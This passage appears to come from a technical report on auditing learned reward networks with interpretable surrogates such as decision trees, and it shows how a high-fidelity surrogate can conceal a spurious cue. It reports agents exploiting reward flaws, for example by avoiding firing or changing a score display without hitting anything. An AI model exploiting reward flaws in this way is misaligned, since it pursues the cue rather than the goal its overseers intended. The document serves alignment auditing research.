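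Resampling shows that the choice is unstable but not which feature the network uses. In this example, most of the trees still start with the wrong feature. If the two features coincide in every transition, no resample can separate them. Refitting without "enemy destroyed" also helps. The flash would take its place and the fit would still be perfect, which would show that one feature can replace the other.

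Pruning can also hide a feature, because it removes the splits that contribute least. The split on "ship hit" reduces the error by only 0.03 out of 1.835, so pruning would remove it first. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) links each pruning step for an agent's policy to the resulting performance. An auditor of a reward network could similarly record the surrogate's fidelity after each step and note which features disappear.

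### Choosing the audit data

The missing transition in the example, a kill without a flash, is unlikely to appear if all the data comes from one expert agent in an unchanged game. An expert behaves much the same way every time, so a cue that accompanies success in one episode accompanies it in nearly all of them. Such data also leaves out most mistakes, which often separate a cue from the intended behaviour.

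Kohler and colleagues found a related problem when they fitted simple models to neural network policies. Fitting only on situations that the neural policy visited worked worse than DAgger, in which the simple model acts, the neural policy labels the situations it reaches, and the simple model is refitted on all the data. Their results are for policies, but the method can be adapted to rewards. The analyst can train one agent on the reward network and another on the surrogate, use the reward network to score the situations that both agents reach, and refit the surrogate with those situations added to its data.

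Adding random behaviour may not be enough. In CartPole, a simulated cart has to balance a pole while staying on a track. Kalra and Brown defined the true reward as 1 when the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. They trained reward models on comparisons of purely random behaviour, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The data therefore contained little evidence about the cart's position.

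The scores of agents trained on these rewards revealed the problem only when Kalra and Brown changed the starting position. When the cart started near the centre, agents trained on a tree-shaped reward with hard outputs scored 200 out of 200, as did agents trained on the true reward. When it started at the edge of the allowed range, the agents trained on the tree-shaped reward averaged 7.7, compared with 172.0 for those trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a neural reward network also did badly there, scoring 20.7. Varying the starting conditions is an easy way to break links between features that would persist through any amount of ordinary play.

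### Trees that are the reward

In 2022, Bewley and Lecue introduced a way to learn a tree-shaped reward directly from preferences, without a reward network. The tree is the reward that the agent optimises, so reading it reveals the actual rule. Their algorithm uses the comparisons to estimate how good each trajectory is, then grows a tree that divides situations into groups and gives each group a reward. When a program supplied the preferences, about 600 comparisons, which would take a person roughly an hour, were enough for most of their tasks.

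One of their failures shows a spurious cue that was visible in the tree. In RoboCar, an agent drives a car to a goal, and the preferences came from a survey of 62 people. The top of the tree sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal. Further down, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and gave a bonus for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily, and most successful trajectories went straight ahead. Agents trained on this reward sometimes reached the goal and sometimes stayed in the corridor. The corridor could appear in the tree only because vertical position was one of the inputs.

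Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) first reported the aircraft experiments in *Reward Learning with Trees*. They used 1,000 synthetic comparisons per run and measured how much performance an agent lost by using the learned reward. A loss of 0 matches the performance of an agent with the true reward, and a loss of 1 matches that of a random agent. The table gives medians over ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Tree grown on preferences | Tree grown on squared error |
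|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another jet | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase another jet | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The better trees had only about 20 leaves and came fairly close to the networks. They lagged most in the "follow" task, where the true reward is linear, though three tasks are too few to establish a pattern. Choosing splits by how many comparisons the tree got wrong worked better than choosing them by squared error. The same change might help an auditor whose surrogate has to preserve the network's ranking of behaviour. Extending the existing tree when new data arrived locked it into poor early splits, a finding that also applies to surrogates, so the researchers regrew the tree from scratch each time.

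The best "chase" tree that Bewley and colleagues examined had 17 leaves and included all four features of the true reward, with the correct penalty for flying below an altitude of 50. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, because the lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. It also used features that the true reward does not, which they interpret as some causal confusion. Yet the agent did slightly better with this tree than with the true reward, perhaps because a penalty for falling behind gave it useful guidance. An unexpected feature in a tree is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't necessarily harmful.

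Kalra and Brown used differentiable trees to extend the idea to images. Their CartPole tree had three internal nodes, and a plot of each node's decisions showed clear boundaries for the pole's angle but none that kept the cart within its range. They call this silent misalignment because agents perform well in the usual setting, but for the wrong reason. The missing boundary is much stronger evidence than the missing flash was in the surrogate, because this tree is the reward itself, with no network behind it that might still use the cart's position.

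For Atari games, they sorted screens by how likely each node was to send them left and looked at the extremes. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks but apparently did not detect when the ball hit one. In Beam Rider, it gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy and 0 once it had. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and the tree seems to have associated the flash with losing a life. Agents trained on the tree's reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. This interpretation is based on a few example screens per node, so it is less certain than the CartPole result, where the plots covered both inputs completely.

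Agents trained with a neural reward network learned from the same Beam Rider preferences also avoided firing, but Kalra and Brown could not diagnose the problem in that network before training an agent. An auditor might therefore train a tree on the same preferences as the network, only to find possible spurious features for the feature list. The network may not use the cues the tree reveals, since even two networks trained on the same data can learn different rules.

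Readable rewards performed less well on complicated tasks. In a grid world with images of the digits 0 to 9, agents achieved 97.3% of the best possible return with soft outputs and 92.9% with hard ones, compared with 97.7% for a neural network. The tree for this task was already hard to interpret. In Beam Rider, no version of the tree had an interquartile mean score above 94.9, while the network's was 254.9. Developers are therefore likely to keep using networks for such tasks, and auditors will have to describe them from outside.

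### Trees that describe a reward network

Distillation fits a simple model to a trained network's outputs. *Editable XAI* (2026) notes that converting a decision tree into a neural network can be exact, but distilling a network into a tree is approximate. The distilled tree also only describes the network. If an analyst corrects a bad rule in the tree, the network still contains that rule, and an agent trained on the network's rewards will still exploit it.

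The 2019 work by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos, which Michaud and colleagues criticised, is an early example of fitting a surrogate to a reward function. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos fitted decision trees to a given reward function and ranked the features by importance in two ways. Global importance is a feature's contribution over all situations, usually measured in a tree with numerical outputs by the total reduction in squared error from the feature's splits. Local importance is its contribution to the reward in one situation, which they estimated with LIME, which varies an input slightly and fits a small linear model to the results. They argued that the features could be trusted as an explanation if the two rankings largely agreed.

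This check cannot reveal a feature outside the list, because both rankings order the same features. In the eight-transition example, the three-leaf tree gives "enemy destroyed" 98% of the global importance and "ship hit" the other 2%. If the list contains only these two, a local ranking around a kill may well put them in the same order. The agreement would look reassuring, although the network ignores kills and depends on the flash. Disagreement between the rankings is still a warning that the explanation varies between situations.

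*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a similar comparison for the more modest purpose of finding typical examples of a reward model's behaviour. It ranks 15 attributes of written answers by how much changing them affects the reward, both over a whole dataset and for individual pairs of answers. It then selects the pairs whose rankings are closest to the overall one.

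A distilled tree can also be complicated for reasons unrelated to what the agent will do. Potential shaping adds a term to the reward that depends only on how some score of the situation changes from one step to the next, and it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A surrogate fitted to the raw output may use many of its leaves to fit such a term. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, instead search for a simpler reward that is equivalent to the original, for example one that is zero in most situations. They point out that a simple fitted model, such as the one Russell and Santos used, will usually not be equivalent to the original. An auditor could combine the two methods by simplifying the reward first and then fitting the tree.

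Kalra and Brown left distilling existing reward networks into their trees for future work. Much of the distillation work since then, including the studies on heat pumps, radio networks and pruning, concerns policies, and its results apply only partly to rewards. Researchers can test a distilled policy by running it and measuring its score, but when the preferences came from people, there is no true reward to compare a distilled reward with.

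For language models, *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses generated text to describe a reward model's preferences and tests each description by editing the answers. If a description says that a property raises the reward, adding that property to an answer should increase the reward and removing it should lower it. For one reward model, its explanations passed the combined test 48.44% of the time, so more than half failed to predict how the reward would change. Explanations by GPT-4o passed 35.57% of the time.

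## Read a good fit with suspicion: how a surrogate conceals a cue

In the eight-transition example, a tree reproduced every reward exactly without the feature that the network used. This can also happen with far more data. A surrogate without the cue can reach high fidelity whenever the listed concepts predict the cue well, and a short formula gives the best fidelity it can reach.

### How concepts absorb a cue

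Suppose a network's output depends only on a cue z, so that R = f(z), while the surrogate has access only to the concept features c. Many inputs share the same concept values, and the surrogate has to give all of them the same reward, even if f(z) differs among them. The single number with the smallest average squared error is their mean. The best possible surrogate is therefore

g(c) = E[f(z) | c],

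which is the average of f(z) over all audit inputs with those concept values. Its error is the variation of f(z) around that average. Dividing this by the total variance of the output gives the fidelity:

R² = 1 − E[Var(f(z) | c)] / Var(f(z)).

The formula measures how well the concepts predict the cue's effect on the audit data, not whether the network uses those concepts.

If the concepts determine the cue, f(z) does not vary among inputs with the same concept values, so R-squared is 1 and the residual is zero everywhere. This was true of the eight transitions, because the screen flashed exactly when an enemy was destroyed or the player's ship was hit. The network's outputs on such data cannot show which feature it uses.

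More often, the concepts only partly predict the cue. The surrogate then attributes the predictable part of the cue's effect to a legitimate concept, and the rest goes into the residual. The residual averages zero for every combination of concept values, so plotting its average against the concepts won't reveal the cue.

If the cue is independent of the concepts, the best surrogate gives every input the same reward and R-squared is 0, which an auditor could hardly miss. But a reward network is unlikely to learn such a cue, because it learns spurious cues precisely when they are correlated with the intended reward. The analyst chooses concepts to capture the intended reward too, so the concepts and the cue will usually be correlated.

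Many networks probably use legitimate concepts as well as a cue, so R = a(c) + f(z). The surrogate can reproduce a(c) in full, which leaves the same error as before. If the two parts tend to rise and fall together, the total variance is larger, so the fidelity is even higher.

### Three networks with nearly the same surrogate

Suppose we have 10,000 transitions from a shooting game in which the agent should earn a reward of 1 for each hit. The score display is visible, and its digits usually change when the agent hits a target.

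| | Digits change | Digits stay the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| No hit | 10 | 9,490 | 9,500 |

One network reads only the digits and outputs 1 when they change. The analyst, who has not thought of the display, fits a surrogate with "hit" as its only feature. The best surrogate gives 490/500 = 0.98 for a hit and 10/9,500 ≈ 0.001 otherwise. Its squared errors add up as follows:

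- Hits: 490 × 0.02² + 10 × 0.98² = 9.80
- No hits: 10 × 0.999² + 9,490 × 0.001² ≈ 9.99

The total is 19.79. The network's average output is 0.05, and its squared deviations from that average add up to 500 × 0.95² + 9,500 × 0.05² = 475. The fidelity is therefore 1 − 19.79/475 = 0.958.

A second network adds 0.5 for a hit and 0.5 for a change in the digits. The surrogate's errors come only from the digit term and are half as large as before, so their squares add up to a quarter of 19.79, or 4.95. The squared deviations of this network's output add up to 470, which gives a fidelity of 1 − 4.95/470 = 0.989. A third network rewards hits alone, and the surrogate matches it perfectly.

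| Network | Surrogate's reward for a hit | Fidelity on this data | Fidelity if digits changed independently of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 0.98 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Half hit, half digits | 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.5 |
| Hits only | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst who saw any of these surrogates would conclude that the network rewards hits. The fidelities differ a little, but nobody could use them to tell the networks apart in practice, because a real network's output also varies for harmless reasons. If the hits-only network's output had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, its fidelity would be 0.0475/(0.0475 + 0.0025) = 0.950, lower than that of the network that ignores hits.

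Partial reliance on a cue is even harder to notice because the surrogate's error shrinks with the square of the cue's weight. With a weight of 0.2 on the digits and 0.8 on hits, the fidelity is 0.998. An agent that found a way to change the digits without hitting anything would still collect a reward of 0.2 each time.

The last column of the table shows fidelities on data in which hits and digit changes are each as common as before but unrelated. The networks are the same, but their fidelities are now far apart. In the original data, hits and digit changes disagree on 20 of 10,000 transitions, and all the evidence that separates the networks is in those 20. An overall score mostly reflects the other 9,980. The next steps of the audit are to examine the residuals on the 20 transitions and to blank the display.

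A stricter standard than fidelity would rule out this mistake. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes surrogates that match a model on data from surrogates that must equal it at every input in a chosen domain. A rule based on hits alone could not equal the digits-only network everywhere, because two screens can both show a hit but have different digits. But proving equality for a large network that reads pixels is much harder than computing R-squared.

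### A legitimate concept in the wrong form

The hidden feature can be a variant of the intended one rather than a separate object such as a score display. The feeding robot's network rewarded the signed offset d between spoon and mouth when it should have penalised the distance |d|. If the analyst lists only the distance, the offset is the hidden cue, and the distance predicts it almost perfectly as long as the spoon stays in front of the face.

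Suppose that 99% of the audit data has the spoon spread evenly between 0 and 20 cm in front of the mouth, and that 1% has it up to 2 cm behind, where the robot slightly overshot. The network outputs d, and the surrogate is −|d|. They agree on every state in front of the mouth. For a spoon at a distance a behind it, the network gives +a and the surrogate −a, a difference of 2a. The square of this difference averages 5.33 over the overshoots, or 0.053 over all the data. The variance of the network's output is about 34.2, so the fidelity is

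1 − 0.053/34.2 ≈ 0.998.

The surrogate is the correct reward, yet it almost perfectly fits a network that would push the spoon through the patient's head. If the same 1% of states were spread up to 20 cm behind the mouth, fidelity would fall to 0.86. A few large mistakes in the audit data are more useful than many small ones, which is another reason not to rely on an expert's behaviour alone.

### Two theorems about misleading explanations

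Lakkaraju and Bastani proved general results of this kind for classifiers. They divide features into those users want a model to use (desired), those users want it to leave out (prohibited), and those users don't mind either way. An explanation is acceptable if it includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones.

The theorems assume that users trust a model if its explanation is acceptable and disagrees with the model on no more than some tolerated share of cases, written ε₊. The model deserves this trust only if its own rule is acceptable. An explanation is "potentially misleading" if the trust it should produce under this assumption differs from the trust the model deserves.

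Write L(S, B) for the share of cases on which explanation S and model B disagree. Theorem 3.1 states that some model B has an explanation S such that

L(S, B) = 0 and S is potentially misleading.

The proof is a small example with two features, x₁ (desired) and x₂ (prohibited), that are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0. Their outputs always match, although the model uses only the prohibited feature. This is the case in which the concepts completely determine the cue.

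Theorem 3.2 covers imperfect correlations. Let B be a model that does not deserve trust, and S its best explanation of any kind. Let B₊ be the acceptable model that comes closest to B, and S₊ the best acceptable explanation of B₊. Two quantities measure how much is lost by leaving out the prohibited features:

- ε_R = L(B₊, B) is the disagreement between the original model and the closest acceptable one. It is small if the other features can stand in for the prohibited ones.
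- ε_A = L(S₊, B₊) − L(S′, B₊), where S′ is the best explanation of B₊ without restrictions. It is small if requiring an acceptable explanation costs little. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the difference negative.)

The theorem states that if

L(S, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊,

then S₊ is potentially misleading. The proof relies on the fact that if two rules differ on a case, any third rule must differ from at least one of them. Applying this twice gives

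L(S₊, B) ≤ L(S₊, B₊) + ε_R = L(S′, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R ≤ L(S, B₊) + ε_A + ε_R ≤ L(S, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

The acceptable explanation therefore stays within the users' tolerance, and they trust a model that they should not.

In the shooting game, suppose B is the digits-only network and the digits are the prohibited feature. The rule "reward a hit" disagrees with B on 20 of the 10,000 transitions, so ε_R is at most 0.002. Both rules are simple enough to explain exactly, so L(S, B) and ε_A are 0. The bound is therefore 0.004, so anyone who would accept 99.6% agreement can be misled.

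The proof counts disagreements, so it doesn't apply directly to average squared error, which doesn't obey the same inequality. The root-mean-square difference does obey it, and the argument works for numerical rewards if that difference replaces L throughout. In either form, the theorem gives a sufficient condition for a misleading explanation to exist, but not the probability that an honest analyst will produce one.

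### How explanations affected trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of the bail model tested this assumption about users. The model used race and gender but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates, the two features the law students most wanted it to use. A third explanation left out all four features.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and missed court dates included | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
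|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the last explanation as after seeing the model itself. The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

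The third row does not fit the assumption behind the theorems. Its explanation left out the desired features, so it was not acceptable by the paper's definition, yet 70% of the students trusted the model. Leaving out the objectionable features seems to be enough to gain most people's trust. Adding the desired ones may increase trust further, but with about ten students per group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. An auditor's surrogate may therefore be persuasive even if it contains few desired features.

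Six other law students could ask for different explanations of the same model, for example how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result is a reason to ask directly about a suspected feature instead of reading a single summary.

### What a good fit leaves out

A surrogate may miss only a small part of a network's output, but that part can be the reason for using a network at all. In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, the network predicted costs best, with an R-squared of 0.87, and the surrogate did worse than an ordinary linear model. The surrogate was also linear and used the same inputs, so its worse predictions must come from fitting it to the network instead of the costs.

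Eshbaugh's experiment on house prices shows that a surrogate can be less accurate than the network in one group and more accurate in another, even when its fidelity is about the same in both. The surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's in districts in the middle of the income range (0.718 against 0.519) but smaller in the richest tenth (0.841 against 0.927). The surrogate had left out something that reduced the network's error in the familiar middle-income districts and increased it in the unfamiliar richest ones.

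For a reward network, the part the surrogate misses could likewise be a spurious cue or a legitimate subtlety, such as a smaller reward for a hit that endangers the player's ship. A high R-squared does not show which. The surrogate can therefore make a reward look either better or cruder than it is.

Averages also hide where a surrogate fails. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) examined surrogates that explain one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model to a neighbourhood of similar inputs. In one experiment, the surrogate agreed with the model being explained markedly less near the target input than over the whole neighbourhood, because most sampled inputs were farther away, where the surrogate fit better. The paper recommends checking agreement at the target input and in any other region that matters for the explanation's purpose. In an audit of a reward network, the regions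 that matter are mainly those with high reward.

### Surrogates that revealed the rule

Surrogates often do find the features a model uses. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) tested a surrogate on a known scoring rule, applied to 126,457 police stops in New York. The rule gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Given about 40 features, the surrogate recovered these three weights and gave every other feature zero. A second test used a risk score from the Chicago police, who had published 16 features and stated that the score used only eight. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the others, which included race and sex.

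In both tests, every feature that the model used was on the list, and the data contained enough cases to tell the features apart. Tan and colleagues argue for listing protected features such as race even if a model supposedly does not use them, because leaving them out spreads any bias over correlated features, where it is harder to see. The same argument applies to a score display.

In their audit of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, by contrast, no surrogate, not even a random forest, brought the typical error below about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Tan and colleagues suspect that the public data lacks important features that the score uses. If so, the available features predicted the missing ones poorly, and the bad fit was a useful warning. With closer stand-ins for the missing features, the surrogate would have fit well enough to remove that warning, but it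 would have been no more accurate about which features the score uses.

Two experiments from November 2026 show how much easier the task becomes when an auditor can query the model freely. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) planted relationships in small networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote a surrogate for each network. With a tool for running calculations, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one.

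The fidelities in this experiment support the conclusion from the shooting game. R-squared was between 0.88 and 0.98 for networks with a planted relationship and between 0.91 and 0.98 for those without, so R-squared alone would not have revealed the relationships. The auditor found them by looking at the terms of the surrogate. Every input was on the list, and the laboratory values were unrelated to the other inputs, so no other feature could take their place. Auditors of reward networks often lack this advantage.

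In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw, such as a reversed risk factor, in each of 24 models trained on data from real stroke patients, whose symptoms are correlated. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and missed only the smallest reversal. The surrogates it built had a mean fidelity of 0.976, but they needed a median of 128 terms, too many to take in at a glance. It also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. Correlated inputs did little harm here, probably because GPT-6 Astra could construct patients with any combination of symptoms, which an analyst with only recorded transitions cannot do.

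The nearest example from reinforcement learning concerns an agent's policy. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) trained agents on the Atari game Pong using the positions and distances of objects, then distilled each policy into a decision tree. One tree chose its moves mainly by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, and the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. Making the opponent invisible reduced the agent's score to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary deep agents trained on the screen image also collapsed, although importance maps of the screen had highlighted the ball along with both paddles.

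The tree could reveal this shortcut because its features included the opponent's paddle. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.99, so the ball's height accounts for about 98% of the variance in the paddle's. If Delfosse and colleagues had included only the ball and the agent's own paddle, a tree could have reproduced most of the agent's moves while appearing to follow the ball.

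Researchers disagree somewhat about whether explanations help when nobody suspects the cue. Adebayo and colleagues found the three kinds they tested ineffective, but *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown cues. Its method trains one model on data with a planted cue and another on clean data, then measures how well the explanations distinguish them. These findings can both be true. In the shooting game, the surrogate of the digits-only network gives 0.98 for a hit and that of the hits-only network gives 1.00, so the two do differ. But an auditor usually has only one network, with no clean version to compare it with, and would have no reason to find 0.98 suspicious.

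### Is a surrogate that predicts well good enough?

The rule "reward a hit" correctly predicts the digits-only network's output on 99.8% of transitions. A defender of surrogates could argue that if we only want to know what the network will output in ordinary play, it hardly matters which feature is responsible. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives this argument some support. It turns explanations into predictors and finds that these come close to the original black box on the datasets tested. It also warns that an explanation could spread its predictive content over forty features, score well and be useless in practice.

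*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right kind of explanation depends on its use. It focuses on Shapley values, which divide the difference between one output and the average output among the features. An analyst can calculate them in two ways, and the digits-only network shows how much the results can differ. For a transition with both a hit and a change in the digits, the network's output is 1 and its average output is 0.05, so the Shapley values divide 0.95 among the features.

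The version that is true to the data measures how much learning each feature changes the expected output. Learning of the hit first raises the expected output from 0.05 to 0.98, and learning of the digits then adds 0.02. In the opposite order, the digits add 0.95 and the hit adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.465 to the hit and 0.485 to the digits. The version that is true to the model measures how much the output changes when each feature changes by itself, which gives 0 to the hit and 0.95 to the digits. A surrogate fitted to correlated data is closer to the first version, which suits questions about the world that produced the data.

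An audit of a reward network needs the second version, because training an agent changes the data. If the agent can change the digits in some other way and the reward for this is high, it will probably learn to do so. The reply therefore holds only if the correlation survives optimisation. It may survive in some games, for instance if only a hit can ever change the score, but establishing this requires knowledge of the game that a fidelity figure doesn't provide.

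*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this objection. It measures a reward's reliance on a set of features by the weights of its best linear approximation, and stresses that these weights depend on the reward, the list of features and the audit data together. In the digits-only network, for example, the weight on hits is 0.0465/0.0475 ≈ 0.98 when "hit" is the only feature listed besides a constant term, but 0 when both features are listed.

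Their main theorem concerns attempts to remove a bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers. They construct four cases in which the original reward, the edited reward, the true reward and all the listed features have the same joint distribution on the audit data. The cases differ only in the policy from which training starts. In the first, the edit works. In the second, it works but also shifts the agent towards a different spurious feature. In the third, the agent shifts in the same way and the true reward does not improve. In the fourth, the edit goes too far and lowers the true reward. No score computed from the audit data, including the R-squared of a surrogate on the listed features, can distinguish these cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward.

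The theorem proves that such cases exist but not that they are common, and it applies to edited rewards rather than first audits. Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small language model with a length penalty and saw one such shift. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. They prove that measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on the trained policies' outputs, before and after the edit, is enough to separate the four cases. This is a strong argument for including an optimised agent's behaviour in the audit data.

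### No direct test on a reward network

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants a cue in a reward network and then distils the network into a simple model. The evidence that a surrogate can mask a cue therefore comes from the mathematics, the bail classifier and experience with other kinds of model.

Several studies have come close to testing whether a surrogate can conceal a cue in a reward network. Tien and colleagues added distractor features to the inputs of reward networks and inspected the results with gradient maps, but did not fit surrogates. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti planted cues and measured how the trained agents behaved. Bewley and colleagues and Kalra and Brown trained trees directly on the preferences, so there was no network for the trees to misrepresent. One of these trees learned to reward missing bricks in Breakout. If a network had learned the same thing,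 a surrogate whose only related feature was "brick hit" might have shown that feature instead.

Masking is certain if the concepts predict the cue closely enough, but how often they do for real reward networks is unknown. It is also unclear how networks usually divide their reliance between a cue and the concept it accompanies, and an even split is much harder to detect than complete reliance. The Seaquest network of Michaud and colleagues would be good for a first experiment because it demonstrably depends on the digits. Researchers could fit one surrogate with the digits on the list and another without them, then compare their fidelities and rules.

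## Analyse the residual for a missing feature

The surrogate of the digits-only network reached a fidelity of 0.958, even though it attributed to hits a reward that the network gives for a change in the score display. This mistake shows in the residual unless hits and digit changes always coincide, in which case the residual is zero everywhere. An analyst can look for it in six steps, using only recorded data and the network's outputs.

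### Computing the residuals

The first step is to compute residuals on data that was not used to fit the surrogate. A deep tree can memorise unusual transitions, so its residuals on its training data are too small. Those transitions are often the ones that separate a cue from a concept. Cross-fitting corrects this bias and still uses all the data. The analyst divides the data into five parts, fits the surrogate on four, computes residuals on the fifth, and repeats until every transition has a residual.

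Each episode should stay in one part of the split, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, show the effect of separating related examples. They scored candidate answers to questions, then subtracted the score predicted from surface features such as word overlap. On one dataset, the remaining correlation with an index of those features was 0.139 when answers to the same question stayed together but 0.047 when they could fall into different parts, so separating them hid most of the correlation.

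In the shooting game, the surrogate has only two values to learn, so training and held-out residuals would hardly differ. Over all 10,000 transitions they are:

| Transitions | Number | Network | Surrogate | Residual | Share of squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, digits change | 490 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.0% |
| Hit, digits stay the same | 10 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 48.5% |
| No hit, digits change | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 50.4% |
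| No hit, digits stay the same | 9,490 | 0 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.1% |

### Errors of form and missing information

A residual may mean only that the surrogate is too simple. To check, the analyst fits a much more flexible model, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to the same concept features. Let m(c) be the average output over all inputs with the concept values c. No model of those features can do better than m(c), and the residual splits into two parts:

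R − g(c) = (m(c) − g(c)) + (R − m(c)).

A flexible model removes the first part of the residual, which comes from the surrogate's functional form, but the second part remains for any model that uses only these features.

Suppose a network gives 1 when the player hits a target with an undamaged ship and 0 otherwise. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, the best weighted sum has a fidelity of only 0.67, but a small tree reaches 1. All of the error therefore came from the weighted sum's form. The surrogate for the digits-only network has a higher fidelity, 0.958, even though it is missing a feature. A forest cannot improve on that figure because the surrogate already has separate values for hits and non-hits.

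Tan and colleagues compared models of increasing flexibility on four risk scores: COMPAS, the Chicago police score, the rule for New York police stops (Stop-and-Frisk) and the online lender Lending Club's loan grades. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between each model's predictions and the score.

| Score and its range | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs of features | Random forest |
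|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-Frisk, 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Replacing straight lines with curves removed about a fifth of the error for Lending Club, so that part of the error came from the model's form. For COMPAS, curves hardly helped. Too little data could also explain the remaining error, since there were fewer than 7,000 people, but Tan and colleagues found that adding 3,000 more reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 raised it only to 2.1. They concluded that missing features were the more pressing problem.

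A trained reward network normally gives the same screen the same reward every time, so the residual is rarely random noise. Whatever the concepts cannot explain must depend on something else in the input, which could be a score display or hundreds of small details that don't matter.

### The largest residuals

The third step is to sort the transitions by the size of the residual and watch those with the largest. In the shooting game, the 20 exceptions come first, with residuals of about 1, and the next largest residual is 0.02. It helps to view each high-residual transition beside one with the same concept values but a small residual. The display is much easier to notice when two screens both show a hit but only one has new digits.

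The mean squared error is 0.979 on the exceptions and about 0.00002 on everything else. The overall error is the weighted average of the two, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* sets out for any division of the data into regions:

0.002 × 0.979 + 0.998 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.002.

Weak cues do not stand out in this way. Suppose harmless details also make the network's output vary, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 10,000 such variations would be about 0.2 by chance, so an analyst would not notice a cue worth 0.05.

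Anything the analyst notices is a guess that needs testing on other episodes. Weon and Kang measured whether subtracting surface features improved the score in cases where a predictor based only on those features was wrong. They point out that selecting cases this way favours a positive result. They still found a large improvement in an artificial example where the score did not depend on the surface features.

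### Partial regression

Suppose the analyst now suspects the digits and runs the obvious test, regressing the residual on the cue (1 when the digits change, 0 when they don't). The slope is 0.042, so the effect looks negligible even though the network's weight on the digits is 1.

The slope is too small because the surrogate has already used hits to account for most of the digits' effect. Let z be the cue and v the part of it that the concepts do not predict, so that v is z minus its prediction. If the network gives the cue a weight of b, the residual contains b·v, and regressing it on z gives

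slope = Cov(b·v, z) / Var(z) = b × Var(v) / Var(z) = b × (1 − R²).

The middle step works because z is the sum of v and a prediction that is uncorrelated with v. R² is the share of the cue's variance that the concepts predict, 0.958 in this example, so the naive slope is 1 × (1 − 0.958) = 0.042. The slope shrinks as the concepts predict the cue better, so it is smallest when masking is most complete.

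Partial regression corrects this in three moves:

1. Predict the network's output from the concepts and keep the residual.
2. Predict the cue from the same concepts and keep what is left over, v.
3. Regress the residual on v.

For the digits-only network, v equals the residual on every transition, and the slope is 1.0. The table compares this with two simpler regressions for all three networks from the shooting game.

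| Network | Output on cue | Residual on cue | Residual on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 1.00 | 0.042 | 1.00 |
| Half hit, half digits | 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.50 |
| Hits only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

Regressing the raw output on the cue gives 0.98 even for a network that ignores the digits, because digit changes accompany hits. Only the estimates in the last column match the true weights.

It does so because of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which statisticians have known since 1907. As Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, states it, the weight of a feature in a least-squares regression on all the features equals its slope in the partial regression. The proof is short. Suppose the full regression gives

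R = a·c + b·z + u.

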